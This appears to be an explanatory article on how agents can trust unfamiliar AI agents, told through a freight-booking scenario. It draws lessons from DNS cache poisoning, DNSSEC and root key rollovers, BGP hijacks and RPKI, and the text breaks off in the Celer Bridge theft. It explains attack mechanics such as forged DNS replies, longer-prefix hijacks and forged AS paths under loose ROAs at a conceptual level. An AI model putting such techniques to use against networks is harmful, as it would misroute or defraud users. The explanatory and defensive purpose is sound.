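# Lessons from Sybil attacks, DNS poisoning and BGP hijacks for trust between AI agents

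## What one agent needs to know about another

An AI agent is a system that takes actions through software. Most current agents run in a loop in which a large language model plans a step, software carries it out by calling a tool or an outside service, and the model uses the result to plan the next step. When its own tools aren't enough, an agent can look for another agent, often one run by a different organisation, and hand over part of the job. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats this search as one more kind of action in the loop, taken either before a task begins or partway through it.

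Agents already have common formats for exchanging messages. Google published one, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), in April 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts it and counts more than 150 organisations that support it. A shared format lets two agents communicate, but it does not establish whether either should believe the other. Agents that deal with strangers face problems much like those the internet has already met. Attackers have forged the answers to name lookups (cache poisoning), announced other networks' addresses as their own (BGP hijacks) and posed as many separate parties (Sybil attacks). Engineers built defences against all three, with very uneven success.

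### A freight booking between strangers

A furniture maker has twelve pallets of chairs to send from Gdańsk to Lyon by Friday. Its purchasing agent may spend up to 3,000 euros and has no carrier on file for that route, so it must find a freight-booking agent, agree a price, pay a deposit and hand over the pickup address. One candidate is Northline Freight, whose agent takes bookings at northline.example (both the carrier and the domain are invented). The two firms have never done business with each other.

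An agent's principal is the party responsible for what the agent does. The furniture maker is the purchasing agent's principal, and Northline is the booking agent's. In this exchange the purchasing agent is the relying party, meaning it has to decide whether to trust what it finds.

The difficulty of that decision depends on who can become a candidate. Jimenez and colleagues describe five settings. A software maker may ship its product with a fixed set of agents. A company's administrator may control which agents run on the company network. A group of firms may agree to share their registrations. An agent may know its partner's domain name and little else, as when a travel service looks up a hotel chain's booking agent. Or an agent may search the whole internet, with no restriction on who provides the agents it finds.

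That last setting makes an ecosystem open, because anyone may join without prior agreement. The list can grow during the task, since an agent that turns up in a search may point to others. Where a software maker, an administrator or a consortium controls the list, it can vet the members before the first query. Jimenez and colleagues find that discovery mechanisms generally assume that the parties have already established trust by other means, but the furniture maker and Northline have no other means of establishing it.

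### Searching, and reading the record

The purchasing agent first queries an agent registry, a service that stores agent records. The query can be a lookup by name, such as Northline's, or a search by need, such as road freight for pallets from Poland to France. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) calls searching by need "capability-centric discovery" and contrasts it with the Domain Name System (DNS), which maps a known name to an address.

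An attacker must interfere with one particular name to exploit a lookup. A search is easier to exploit because the attacker only has to appear among the results. They can do this by registering a record that lists skills that are in demand, or twenty such records under different names.

The agent record is a short file. In A2A it is called an agent card, and the agent's operator publishes it at a fixed path on their own domain. *A2A agent cards*, from specification.website, lists the required fields, which include a name, a description, a version, the network addresses where the agent accepts messages, and a list of skills. Signatures are optional. Northline's record would give its name, a line about road freight, an address at northline.example, and perhaps two skills, quoting and booking.

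All of this is the publisher's own account. Wibowo and Polyzos accept such self-declared records for closed marketplaces, but point out that in an open network a malicious agent can claim abilities it lacks or pose as a reputable service. Even if the record is honest, a registry operator, or an intruder on the registry's servers, could replace Northline's address with another and leave the rest unchanged.

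### What a signature shows

A digital signature guards against that kind of tampering. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, sets out the procedure. The signer has a pair of keys, a private one that must stay secret and a public one that anyone may have. Signing software usually runs the record through a hash function, which condenses it to a short string of fixed length, and then combines that string with the private key to produce the signature. A reader hashes the record as it arrived and uses the public key to test the result against the signature. If a single character has changed on the way, the test fails, and without the private key nobody can in practice produce a signature that passes.

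A pass therefore shows that the holder of a particular private key signed exactly this text, but that holder could be anyone. In NIST's example, a person can create a new key pair, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. So NIST distinguishes verifying a signature, which is arithmetic, from validating it, which also requires assurance that the claimed signer owns the key pair and holds the private key. A pass also does not show that the text is current. A record that Northline signed two years ago and has since replaced will still verify. According to NIST, a failure shows only that this key does not verify this signature on the data, and nothing can be inferred from it about whether the data are correct.

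The relying party needs someone to vouch that a key belongs to a given name. A certificate authority (CA) does this for websites by checking that an applicant controls a domain, then signing a certificate that ties the domain to the applicant's public key. But the relying party then needs the CA's public key and a reason to trust it, which may require a signature from a higher-level CA. The chain of trust ends at a trust anchor, a key that the relying party accepts without further proof, usually because it came with the software.

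ICANN's *DNSSEC*, an explainer from the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, describes a chain of trust for signed DNS data. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, use the DNS root's key to verify the key of "org", and the "org" key to verify the key of icann.org. The real mechanism has an extra step, with the same effect. Most resolvers hold a single trust anchor, the root's public key. If any level in between has no signatures, the chain breaks there. A chain can establish only what its links verify, which here is that a key belongs with a name. It doesn't show whether the company with that name delivers furniture on time.

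### From name to address to route

The purchasing agent now has a record containing a name, but the network cannot deliver packets to a name. *On the Naming and Binding of Network Destinations* restates Shoch's distinction between a name, which identifies what you want, an address, which identifies where it is, and a route, which identifies a way to get there. On the internet, DNS translates names into addresses and the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) supplies the routes between networks, and either system can fail independently of the other.

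A DNS lookup begins on the purchasing agent's machine, where a simple program called a stub resolver sends the query to a recursive resolver, which the network operator often runs. The recursive resolver has a built-in list of root servers. It queries one of them for northline.example, and the root server refers it to the servers for "example", which refer it to Northline's server. The IETF, the internet's main standards body, defines an authoritative server in *DNS Terminology* (2024) as one that knows the content of a zone "from local knowledge". A zone is the part of the DNS that one party administers. Northline's server is authoritative for its zone and replies with an address, say 200.2.16.5.

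The recursive resolver then caches the answer for up to its time to live, a limit the zone's owner sets, and gives the stored copy to everyone else who asks. This saves a great deal of traffic, but it also means that a forged answer in the cache reaches all of that resolver's users until it expires. ICANN explains that in the original DNS design, a resolver could check only that a reply appeared to come from the address it had queried, and a sender can fake that address.

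Once the purchasing agent's machine has an address, it sends packets through other networks, which need routing information to forward them. The internet consists of autonomous systems (ASes), networks that each have their own number and routing policy. Each AS uses BGP to announce to its neighbours which prefixes it can reach, and they may pass the announcement on to their own neighbours. A prefix is a block of addresses that share their leading bits, and the number after the slash is how many bits they share. The prefix 200.0.0.0/8 fixes 8 of an address's 32 bits and so covers 2<sup>24</sup>, or about 16.8 million, addresses. The prefix 200.2.16.0/20 fixes 20 bits and covers 4,096.

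When a router receives several routes to the same prefix, it first applies its own network's preferences, then breaks ties by choosing the route that crosses the fewest ASes. *BGP-4* (Rekhter, 2006) gives several further tie-breakers. The router doesn't compare routes to prefixes of different lengths this way. If it accepts routes to both a /8 and a /20 inside that /8, it keeps both and sends each packet by the longest prefix that matches the packet's destination address.

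*Large-Scale IP Routing*, a chapter of a networking textbook, uses these same numbers to illustrate the rule's sensible origin. A provider holds 200.0.0.0/8, and one of its customers uses 200.2.16.0/20. The customer moves to a rival provider but wants to keep its addresses, so other networks keep the /8 route to the old provider and add a /20 route to the new one. A packet for 200.2.16.5 matches both routes and goes to the new provider because the /20 prefix is longer.

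An outsider can use the rule as easily as a customer can. A network that announces a longer prefix than the rightful holder's will attract traffic from every network that accepts the announcement, even if the path is roundabout. BGP does not check whether the announcing network holds the addresses when it selects a route. Each network decides whether and how to filter announcements.

### Connecting, and judging past conduct

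Once packets arrive, the two machines set up an encrypted connection. The server presents a certificate for northline.example, and the purchasing agent's software traces it to a trust anchor. This stops an impostor who has diverted the traffic, unless the impostor has also obtained a valid certificate for the domain. Jimenez and colleagues judge that a domain certificate alone does not establish trust in the agent behind it, even when the real Northline is at the other end.

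Jimenez and colleagues describe a seven-step flow, from resolving the name, through fetching the records and authenticating, to sending the first task. None of the steps covers past conduct, yet the purchasing agent is about to pay a deposit. Its own log is empty because this is a first encounter, but it could consult ratings from earlier customers or a score that the registry publishes. However, a carrier can write its own ratings under invented customers' names, and one that lost a shipment last year can come back under a new name with no history, which is known as whitewashing. The agent record helps little here because A2A deliberately leaves out what an agent does inside its own process.

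### Five questions

The purchasing agent's problem comes down to five questions, each with a short name:

1. Authenticity: is the record the one its owner published?
2. Authority: was the publisher entitled to that name or address?
3. Delivery: does traffic reach the right place?
4. Number: how many separate parties stand behind the names on offer?
5. Conduct: will this agent behave well?

Discussions of agent trust often fail to separate some of these. In *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, for example, Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025) want registries to show that an agent is who it claims to be, reveal tampering with its claimed abilities, and allow access to be withdrawn when an agent violates trust. Proving identity concerns authority, and detecting tampering concerns authenticity. Withdrawing access is a response to bad conduct, and comes after the furniture maker has lost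 its deposit. A registry could do all three without showing how many owners are behind ten registered names.

A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the next, as authenticity and authority show. Suppose a fraudster makes a key pair, writes a record for "Northline Freight" that points to the fraudster's own server, and signs it. The signature verifies, and the record is exactly what the fraudster published, but the fraudster had no right to the name. Checking the record against a chain of trust would expose this, but the fraudster might then register northline-freight.example and get a proper certificate for it. The fraudster would then have real authority over that name, and could still deceive agents that mistake it for the established carrier's.

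Delivery can also fail when authority is in order. Suppose Northline owns its domain, has signed its record and has the correct address in DNS, but another network announces 200.2.16.0/24, a smaller block inside Northline's /20. Packets for the booking agent now go to that network. The certificate check should stop a stranger there from taking the booking, but the request still doesn't reach Northline, so the pallets miss their Friday deadline.

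Correct delivery does not show an agent how many independent parties it is dealing with. Suppose a purchasing agent's search returns three carriers, each with its own domain, a valid certificate and a server that traffic reaches correctly. One owner runs all three and quotes 1,900, 1,950 and 2,000 euros for a job that usually costs 1,400. Nobody has forged anything, but the agent takes the lowest offer believing it has compared competitors. Using several names is not necessarily fraud, since freight groups do run several brands. The harm comes when a relying party counts the names as independent.

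Independent owners may still behave badly or make mistakes. Suppose the company register confirms that five carriers have five different owners. One of them takes deposits and never sends a truck. Another is honest, but its agent misreads the weight of the load and books a van that is too small. Wibowo and Polyzos make the general point that a hallucination, a plausible but false output from a language model, becomes a financial mistake once the agent can transact.

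A company that cannot prove it wrote a record may still be reliable. A family haulier that has never signed a record may have delivered on time for twenty years, but the purchasing agent cannot tell its record from one that an impostor wrote in its name.

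## Forged name lookups and signed DNS records

A DNS record is authentic if the relying party receives what the holder of the name published and the holder has not since withdrawn it. When the purchasing agent looks up northline.example, the authentic answer is the address that Northline put in its zone. The original DNS offered no real way to check this, so anyone who could produce a plausible answer fast enough could send a resolver's users to any address they chose.

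### The race to answer first

An outsider can poison a resolver's cache by forging a reply to one of its queries. If the resolver has no address for northline.example, it queries Northline's server and waits a few hundredths of a second. The reply normally comes as a single packet with no handshake beforehand, so its return address is easy to fake.

The resolver therefore compares the reply with its query. The reply must appear to come from the server the resolver queried and arrive at the port (a numbered slot on the resolver's machine) that the query was sent from. It must also repeat the question and the query ID, a 16-bit number the resolver picked for that query.

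An attacker can know most of this in advance. Server addresses are public, and the attacker knows the question because they prompted it, either by querying the resolver directly or by getting one of its users to open a web page that refers to the name. Before 2008, many resolvers also sent every query from the same port, which left the attacker only the query ID to guess, out of 65,536 possible values. The attacker sends a burst of forged replies, each with a different ID. If one matches before the real answer arrives, the resolver stores the forgery and ignores the real answer.

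With time for 100 forged replies, the attacker wins such a race with a probability of 100 in 65,536, or about 0.15%. An attacker who lost used to have to wait, because the resolver cached the real answer and did not ask again until the time to live ran out. If Northline had set that to a day, the attacker got one race a day. Cache poisoning was already an old idea by 2008, as CERT/CC's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008) points out, but the wait between attempts made it slow.

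### Kaminsky's way around the wait

In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to restart the race at will. The attacker asks the resolver for a name under northline.example that nobody has ever looked up, such as a1.northline.example. The cache can't hold an answer for that name, so the resolver has to send a query, which starts a new race. If the attacker loses, Northline's server replies that a1 does not exist. The resolver caches that reply for a1 only, so the attacker can try again with a2.

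Forging the address of a1.northline.example would gain the attacker little by itself, because nobody needs that address. The forged reply is therefore a referral that directs the resolver to a name server for northline.example and gives the attacker's own address for that server. Resolvers accepted such extra information as long as it concerned the zone they were asking about. The vulnerability database GCVE calls such referrals "in-bailiwick referrals". Once the resolver accepts one forged referral, it sends every later question about Northline's domain to the attacker.

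The arithmetic is short. If each race has a 100 in 65,536 chance, the probability of at least one win in *n* races is

1 − (1 − 100/65,536)<sup>*n*</sup>

which passes one half at 454 races and reaches 99% at about 3,000. At one race a day, 454 races take fifteen months. At ten races a second they take 45 seconds. US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, warned that attackers now had tools that could reliably poison a domain of their choosing on most DNS software then in use.

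Kaminsky told the software makers about the flaw before he told the public. DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators and researchers, records that they met at Microsoft's offices on 31 March 2008 and that almost all of them released patches together on 8 July. The plan was to keep the details secret until 6 August so that operators had time to install the patches. On 21 July someone guessed the flaw more or less correctly on a blog, and the security firm Matasano confirmed it.

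The patches made resolvers send each query from a randomly chosen port. A port number also has 16 bits, so guessing both values takes up to 65,536 times as much work (somewhat less in practice, because some ports are reserved). With the same 100 forgeries per race, an attacker now needs about 30 million races for an even chance of success, which takes 34 days at ten races a second. *CERT VU#800113 Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (Clegg, 2008) lists djbdns, PowerDNS and Unbound as programs that did not have the weakness. They already chose their ports at random.

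### Why randomness was only a patch

These measures made a lucky guess less likely, but they gave a resolver no way to tell a forged answer from a real one. A well-equipped attacker can still send more than 100 forgeries per race or run many races at once. *CVE-2008-1447* (2008), an advisory from ISC, which maintains the widely used resolver software BIND, credits the new versions with "increased resilience" but calls DNSSEC "the only full solution". *DNS Resilience against Forged Answers* (Hubert and van Mook, 2009) made the hardening measures part of an internet standard, but presented them as an interim step until engineers could secure the protocol more fully.

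An attacker who can read the query in transit, for instance after diverting it with a BGP hijack, does not need to guess the port and the ID and can copy them into the forged reply. The defence also depends on both numbers being unpredictable.

In October 2025 that assumption failed in BIND. ISC's *CVE-2025-40780* (2025) explains that, because of a weak random number generator, an attacker could in specific circumstances predict both the port and the query ID that BIND would use next. The attacker would then need one well-timed forgery instead of billions. Amit Klein and Omer Ben Simhon of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem reported the flaw, which affected every release series from 9.16 to 9.21. ISC rated its severity 8.6 out of 10 and offered no workaround except upgrading, but knew of no active attacks.

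ISC disclosed a second BIND flaw, CVE-2025-40778, the same day. BIND was too lenient about which records it accepted from a reply, so an attacker could add records that the resolver had never requested and have them cached. That month NLnet Labs, the Dutch organisation behind Unbound, fixed a related problem, CVE-2025-11411, in which unrequested name server records in a reply could replace the resolver's information about which servers handled a zone. Kaminsky's attack, seventeen years earlier, had also relied on unrequested records in replies.

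The Rebirthday attack, which NLnet Labs had patched in Unbound that July as CVE-2025-5994, revived an older trick. If a resolver has many queries open for the same name, each with its own ID, a forged reply needs to match only one of them. On a fixed port, 100 forgeries have a 0.15% chance of producing a match before the real reply arrives if one query is open, and about a 14% chance if 100 are. (The name comes from the birthday paradox, the surprisingly high chance that two people in a small group share a birthday.) Resolvers had long prevented this by merging identical questions into one query. But some resolvers tell the servers they query which part of the internet the user is in, so that the servers can direct the user to a nearby machine. Because the answer may vary with location, the resolver sends a separate query for each one, which again allows many open queries for the same name.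 Unbound was vulnerable only where an operator had turned this feature on.

### How DNSSEC checks an answer

With DNSSEC, resolvers can rely on signatures instead of values that an attacker might guess. The holder of a zone signs its records, and a validating resolver checks the signatures and rejects any answer that fails, even if it arrived first.

A signed zone normally has two key pairs. *Upcoming Root KSK Rollover*, by the DNS software maker Secure64, explains what each one does. The zone-signing key (ZSK) does the routine signing, and the operator can replace it every few months without involving anyone else. The key-signing key (KSK) signs only the zone's list of keys. It changes less often because the parent zone publishes a reference to it, so the two operators have to coordinate each change.

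When the purchasing agent's resolver looks up Northline's address, it works upwards like this:

1. It receives the address record together with a signature made with Northline's ZSK.
2. It fetches the list of public keys that Northline's zone publishes, and uses the ZSK on that list to verify the signature on the address.
3. It verifies the list itself, which carries a signature made with Northline's KSK.
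4. It fetches the DS record (for "delegation signer") for northline.example from the parent zone, "example". A DS record contains a hash of the child's KSK. The resolver hashes the KSK it received from Northline and compares the two.
5. It checks the signature on the DS record using the ZSK of "example", and repeats the same steps for that zone, whose own DS record is in the root zone.
6. It verifies the root's list of keys with the root KSK, of which it already holds a copy.

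The last step has to work differently because the root has no parent to publish a DS record for it. Resolvers instead rely on a stored copy of the root KSK, their trust anchor (Wijayatunga, 2026, *Root Zone KSK Rollover*).

An attacker who uses Kaminsky's method against a resolver that does all this may still win a race and plant a false referral. But the attacker's server can't sign an address with Northline's key, so the resolver discards whatever it sends and returns an error, and users get an outage instead of reaching an impostor. The random numbers are still useful because, as Hubert and van Mook note, a resolver that can discard obvious forgeries early saves a lot of computation.

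DNSSEC also has to protect answers that contain no record. An attacker might falsely reply that a2.northline.example does not exist, or that Northline's zone is unsigned. To prove that a name does not exist, a signed zone returns a signed statement that there are no names in the range where it would fall, such as between "a" and "b". The parent zone uses the same method to prove that a child zone has no DS record, so a resolver can distinguish a zone that never adopted DNSSEC from one whose signatures someone removed in transit. Many domains are unsigned, and for those the resolver still relies on port numbers and query IDs.

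Each signature has a start and an end date, which limits how long an attacker can replay an old signed record. Until the signature expires, a resolver may still accept the old address for Northline, even if Northline replaced it this morning. The stub resolver on the purchasing agent's own machine usually doesn't check signatures itself. It relies on the resolver's result, so the agent has to trust both the connection to that resolver and the people who run it.

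### Replacing the root key

Every validating resolver keeps its own copy of the root key, and nobody has a complete list of these resolvers. If the root switches to a new key and a resolver has only the old one, that resolver rejects genuine answers. The root zone has carried signatures since 2010, and ICANN has replaced the key twice, in October 2018 and October 2026.

The root key-signing key (KSK) stays in special hardware. IANA, the part of ICANN that administers the root zone, explains in *Root KSK Ceremonies* that staff and outside representatives of the internet community meet about four times a year to use it. At a typical ceremony, they sign the root zone-signing keys (ZSKs) for the coming three months.

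Many resolvers can pick up a new root key-signing key (KSK) on their own. The root's operators publish the new KSK in the root zone's list of keys, which is signed with the current KSK. According to *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026), a resolver can add the new key to its trusted set once it has observed and validated it for 30 days. The delay is a precaution against theft of the current key. A thief with a copy could sign a list containing a key of their own, but would have to keep showing the resolver that false list for a month without the operators noticing.

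ICANN had planned the first change of the root key for October 2017. Shortly before, resolvers with a new feature had begun to report which root keys they trusted. *Analyzing the KSK roll* (2018), from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, shows that the share of reporting sources that seemed to trust only the old key climbed to 20% and began to fall only in May 2018. Wessels and Arends, who work at Verisign and ICANN, recall that the data was also very noisy. Some resolvers reported keys that the root had never used. Others reported the new key one time and only the old key the next, perhaps because several machines shared one internet address. ICANN postponed the change by a year and used the time to contact software developers who had not added the new key to their code.

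On 9 October 2018, two days before the change, about 5% of sources still did not report trusting the new key. ICANN went ahead anyway, and little broke. Huston (2018), in *Measuring the KSK Roll*, estimated that the change may have affected at most 0.1% to 0.2% of users. The first figure is higher because it counts each resolver as one source, whether it serves a test bench or a million subscribers, and because many users have a second resolver to fall back on. ICANN had therefore postponed the change partly because of a measure that was a poor guide to harm, although the delay did get some outdated software fixed.

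The next change took eight years instead of the intended three. The pandemic kept people from travelling to the ceremonies. Then, according to a timeline from NOG.FI, the Finnish network operators' group, ICANN generated a key in 2023 but had to abandon it because the maker of the hardware holding it was about to end support. ICANN generated the replacement, KSK-2024, in April 2024 and published it in the root zone on 11 January 2025. It reported that more than 95% of reporting resolvers had adopted the new key by July 2026, at almost the same pace as in the earlier change. Wessels and Arends also found that about 3.5% still held the key from 2010, which ICANN had revoked in 2019.

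The switch took place on 11 October 2026. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS, relays ICANN's statement four days later that the change had gone as planned and that ICANN was looking into reports of some affected systems. *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, an article in the German newsletter Domain Brief, likewise found no large disruption and no complaint on the mailing list where DNS operators discuss outages. It did find isolated trouble, with an administrator reporting that validating mail servers on Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer resolve signed domains and that email had got stuck.

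Niiranen (2026) describes one failure in *ASUS missed the key*. The day after the switch, Reddit's main site resolved through his home router, but the hosts that serve its images did not. The router was an ASUS model running the latest firmware, which had been released six weeks earlier and contained only the old root key. Google's and Cloudflare's resolvers could look up the same names, and so could the router when he asked it to skip validation. The new key had been public for 21 months, but the router's DNS program, dnsmasq, doesn't use the 30-day procedure. It depends on the vendor to ship new keys in a software update, and ASUS had not done so.

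Niiranen tested a single router with DNSSEC checking on, a setting ASUS may well leave off by default. Nobody has published a count of affected users. The case still shows a problem that the success of the overall change can hide. A security check with an out-of-date trust anchor blocks honest parties, and the people who depend on it see only websites that fail at random. Some will fix that by turning the check off, as one customer of an American internet provider reported doing that week.

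The old key remains in the root's list for now. JPRS says it will be revoked on 11 January 2027, and IANA has scheduled its deletion for the following April, when it also plans to generate a successor to KSK-2024. Domain Brief reports that the successor will use ECDSA signatures instead of RSA, and that the RSA key is due to retire in 2029. The key changes in 2018 and 2026 did not test a switch of algorithm, because resolvers had to learn a new key but still checked it by the same method.

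### Where a valid signature stops helping

According to ICANN, DNSSEC is meant to verify that DNS responses are legitimate and that nobody has modified them in transit. How far a "legitimate" response can be trusted depends on who controls the name and what they do with it.

Northline cannot edit the "example" zone directly. It submits changes to its name server entries and DS record through its account with a registrar, the company that sold it the domain, and the registrar forwards them to the registry that runs the parent zone. Someone who steals the account password can point the domain at new servers and then delete the DS record, so that the domain looks as if it had never used DNSSEC. Or they can submit a DS record for their own key, and every check from the address to the root then passes.

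In this situation, a valid signature shows that the record came from whoever currently controls the registration. It does not show that this party is Northline, because the resolver has no other way to know who Northline is. Of the five questions, the failure falls under authority.

In 2019 Talos, Cisco's security research group, described a campaign it named Sea Turtle. Between January 2017 and early 2019 the attackers, who Talos believed were state-backed, compromised at least 40 organisations in 13 countries. They broke into registrars and other companies that manage domain names, redirected the targets' domains to servers they controlled, and collected the passwords of people who tried to log in.

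DNSSEC helps against an intruder who changes a domain's addresses but not its keys. In the same wave of hijackings, attackers redirected the domain of Packet Clearing House, a non-profit organisation that runs DNS infrastructure. Its director, Bill Woodcock, told the journalist Brian Krebs that DNSSEC had blocked the attack almost completely. The attackers still captured the email passwords of two travelling employees, because their phones were using hotel resolvers instead of the organisation's own signature-checking resolvers. But a more careful intruder with the same access would have removed or replaced the DS record first. The most important protections here are strong logins at the registrar and a lock that makes the registry confirm any change with the owner through a separate channel.

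An attacker who uses a lookalike domain such as northline-freight.example doesn't need to break into anything. The attacker can sign that zone as properly as Northline signs its own, and the signature doesn't show whether the name resembles someone else's. A program that already has the correct name is harder to fool than a person, because it compares names character by character and will reject north1ine.example, which has a digit in place of the "l". But an agent that got the name from a search or a stranger's recommendation has no correct name to compare it with.

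DNSSEC does not protect against a dishonest domain owner. If Northline itself is the cheat, flawless DNSSEC only confirms that the purchasing agent is paying Northline. DNSSEC also doesn't verify the claims an owner publishes in DNS. A zone can hold free text, and if Northline publishes a line stating that it is a licensed haulier, the signature shows only that the holder of Northline's zone published the line. If the furniture maker has kept the signed record and the keys that verify it, Northline will have a hard time denying later that the statement appeared under its name, but this evidence doesn't recover the deposit.

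## False route announcements and address authorisation

A signed DNS answer can give the purchasing agent Northline's correct address, 200.2.16.5, but whether packets reach that address depends on what other networks have announced in BGP. Each announcement contains a prefix and an AS path, the list of networks it has crossed. Each network adds its own number to the front of the path before passing the announcement on, so the last number identifies the origin, the network where the addresses are supposedly in use.

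Authority over an address block is the right to decide which AS may be its origin, and it comes from allocation. IANA gives large blocks to five regional internet registries, which give parts of them to internet providers, which give smaller parts to their customers. Northline's right to 200.2.16.0/20 comes from a chain like this. *BGP Prefix Origin Validation* (Mohapatra, Scudder and colleagues, 2013) describes a check that the prefix holder has authorised the AS claiming to originate the prefix. The check covers only the end of the path, so an announcement can name the right origin and still contain a link that doesn't exist, or a real link that the network in the middle should not have offered.

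### Pakistan Telecom and YouTube

In February 2008 the government of Pakistan ordered a block on YouTube because of a video it considered anti-Islamic. Pakistan Telecom carried out the order by announcing a false route. YouTube was announcing 208.65.152.0/22, a range of 1,024 addresses. Pakistan Telecom announced 208.65.153.0/24, the quarter of that range that contained all three of youtube.com's addresses, to attract the country's YouTube traffic and discard it.

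Pakistan Telecom also passed the route to its international provider, PCCW Global, which forwarded it to the rest of the world. RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* reconstructs what happened next, using the routes that networks around the world reported to its collectors. The false /24 appeared at 18:47 UTC on 24 February and reached its widest extent within two minutes. YouTube took 80 minutes to announce its own /24. Routers then had two routes with prefixes of equal length and chose between them by the usual criteria, such as the shorter path, so Pakistan Telecom kept some of the traffic.

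Eleven minutes later YouTube announced the same addresses as two /25s, which routers would prefer to the /24 if they accepted them. Many networks ignore anything longer than a /24, so only 21 of the networks reporting to RIPE NCC had one of the /25s, while 105 had the /24. The hijack ended at 21:01, when PCCW withdrew the routes. An attacker who announces a /24 inside Northline's /20 would have the same advantage, because Northline could announce the same /24 but couldn't rely on other networks to accept a more specific route.

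An article on CircleID points out that PCCW had not checked whether its customer was entitled to the prefix. Networks further away relied on PCCW.

### Hijacks, leaks and accidents

Network engineers usually call a deliberate false route a "hijack" and an accidental one a "route leak", but the Pakistani route was both. Pakistan Telecom meant to capture traffic within Pakistan but also captured traffic in Europe by accident. *A Brief History of the Internet's Biggest BGP Incidents* (Madory, 2023) notes that experts disagree about how to distinguish the two, and instead sorts incidents by the kind of error.

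In an origin error, a network announces addresses it doesn't control as its own. This can happen by accident, as in 1997, when a software bug made a router in AS 7007 announce a large part of the internet's address space, in small blocks that other routers preferred to the genuine routes. In a path error, the origin is correct but a network has inserted itself into the path. The Nigerian carrier MainOne did this in November 2018, when a configuration mistake passed routes from its peers, including large content networks, to its own providers. One provider, China Telecom, spread the routes further, and much of the traffic for those content networks went through China.

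A BGP hijack is easiest to define without reference to motive, as the announcement of a prefix by a network not entitled to originate it. A router can't detect intent, but it can compare an announcement with a list of which networks may originate which prefixes. A route leak occurs when a genuine route spreads to a network that should not have received it.

### How the RPKI authorises an origin

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) represents the chain of address allocation as a chain of certificates. A holder's certificate lists its public key and address blocks, and the holder can issue further certificates only for addresses inside those blocks. The trust anchors are the five regional internet registries (AFRINIC, APNIC, ARIN, LACNIC and RIPE NCC).

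A holder uses its key to sign a Route Origin Authorization (ROA), which states that a particular AS may originate a particular prefix. The ROA can set a maximum length, which lets the AS announce smaller blocks inside the prefix down to that size. Holders can run their own signing software or let their registry do everything.

Networks that want to use ROAs run a program that downloads them all, checks the signatures up to the trust anchors and gives the resulting list to the network's routers. Route origin validation (ROV) then sorts every announcement into one of three outcomes. Cooper, Heilman and colleagues (2013), in *On the Risk of Misbehaving RPKI Authorities*, define them in terms of the prefix and origin AS:

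- **Valid:** a ROA covers the prefix, names the same origin AS and allows a prefix of that length.
- **Invalid:** at least one ROA covers the prefix, but none of them matches the announcement.
- **Not found** (or "unknown"): no ROA covers the prefix.

A network that enforces ROV drops invalid routes and accepts the rest. The third outcome exists because adoption is partial. The IETF explains that a system of positive statements would normally treat anything it can't confirm as invalid, but many genuine prefixes have no ROA, and rejecting routes to them would cut off their holders.

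Suppose Northline publishes a ROA that lets only its own AS originate 200.2.16.0/20 and sets no maximum length. If another network announces 200.2.16.0/24, the announcement is invalid because it has the wrong origin and its prefix is longer than the ROA allows. Without a ROA, the same announcement is "not found" and routers accept it.

Even a network that drops invalid routes can lose packets to a hijacker. Suppose the purchasing agent's provider rejects the false /24 and keeps the genuine /20, but its route to the /20 runs through a neighbour that does no validation. The neighbour has both routes, so it forwards the packet along the /24 to the attacker. The provider's routing table contains nothing suspicious. *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (2026) estimates that such attacks have an overall success probability of 14.1% on a model of the current internet with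 77,600 ASes, and that some targeted attacks reach 99.5%.

### How a loose ROA approves a forgery

ROV reads the origin from the AS path, which is only text that the sender supplies, so a hijacker can write the victim's number at the end of it. Whether this works well depends on how the victim set the maximum length, as *The Use of maxLength in the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI)* (Gilad, Goldberg and colleagues, 2022) shows with an example.

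An organisation with AS 64496 holds 192.168.0.0/16. It announces that prefix and one smaller block, 192.168.225.0/24. To save trouble, it publishes a single ROA for the /16 with a maximum length of 24. This authorises all 511 prefixes from /16 to /24 within that address space, although the organisation announces only two of them.

The hijacker, AS 64511, picks 192.168.0.0/24 from the other 509 and announces it with the path "64511, 64496". The path falsely implies that AS 64496 originated the block and passed it to AS 64511. Routers treat the forged route as valid because a ROA covers the prefix, names AS 64496 and allows a /24. Nobody else announces that /24, and routers prefer the longest matching prefix, so they use the forged route instead of the genuine /16 for addresses in that block.

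A minimal ROA lists only the two prefixes that the organisation announces. The table compares the outcomes.

| Announcement | Origin in the path | Loose ROA | Minimal ROA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine 192.168.0.0/16 | 64496 | Valid | Valid |
| Hijacker's 192.168.0.0/24 | 64511 | Invalid | Invalid |
| Hijacker's 192.168.0.0/24 | 64496, forged | Valid | Invalid |
| Hijacker's 192.168.0.0/16 | 64496, forged | Valid | Valid |

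The last row remains a weakness under either ROA, but a smaller one. The hijacker now has to compete with the real /16, and its path is one network longer because it must include both numbers. Some networks, mostly those close to the hijacker, will still choose the false route.

Loose ROAs were common in June 2017, when about 12% of the prefixes in ROAs had a maximum length longer than the prefix itself. Of those, 84% were open to this attack. Gilad and colleagues recommend avoiding the setting in most cases, but concede that some holders need to authorise routes they aren't using. For example, a company under a flood of junk traffic may have a protection service announce a smaller block of its addresses, filter out the junk and send the rest back. New ROAs take much longer to spread than new routes, so the company has to publish the authorisation before any attack begins. Until the service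 announces the block, a hijacker can announce it instead, forging the service's number as the origin.

### The Celer Bridge theft

In August 2022 a thief used a loose ROA to steal from customers of Celer Bridge, a service that moves cryptocurrency between blockchains. Celer hosted part of its website on Amazon's servers, at an address inside 44.224.0.0/11. Amazon announced that block of about two million addresses as a single prefix, but its ROAs let three of its ASes originate the surrounding /10 or any prefix within it down to a /24.

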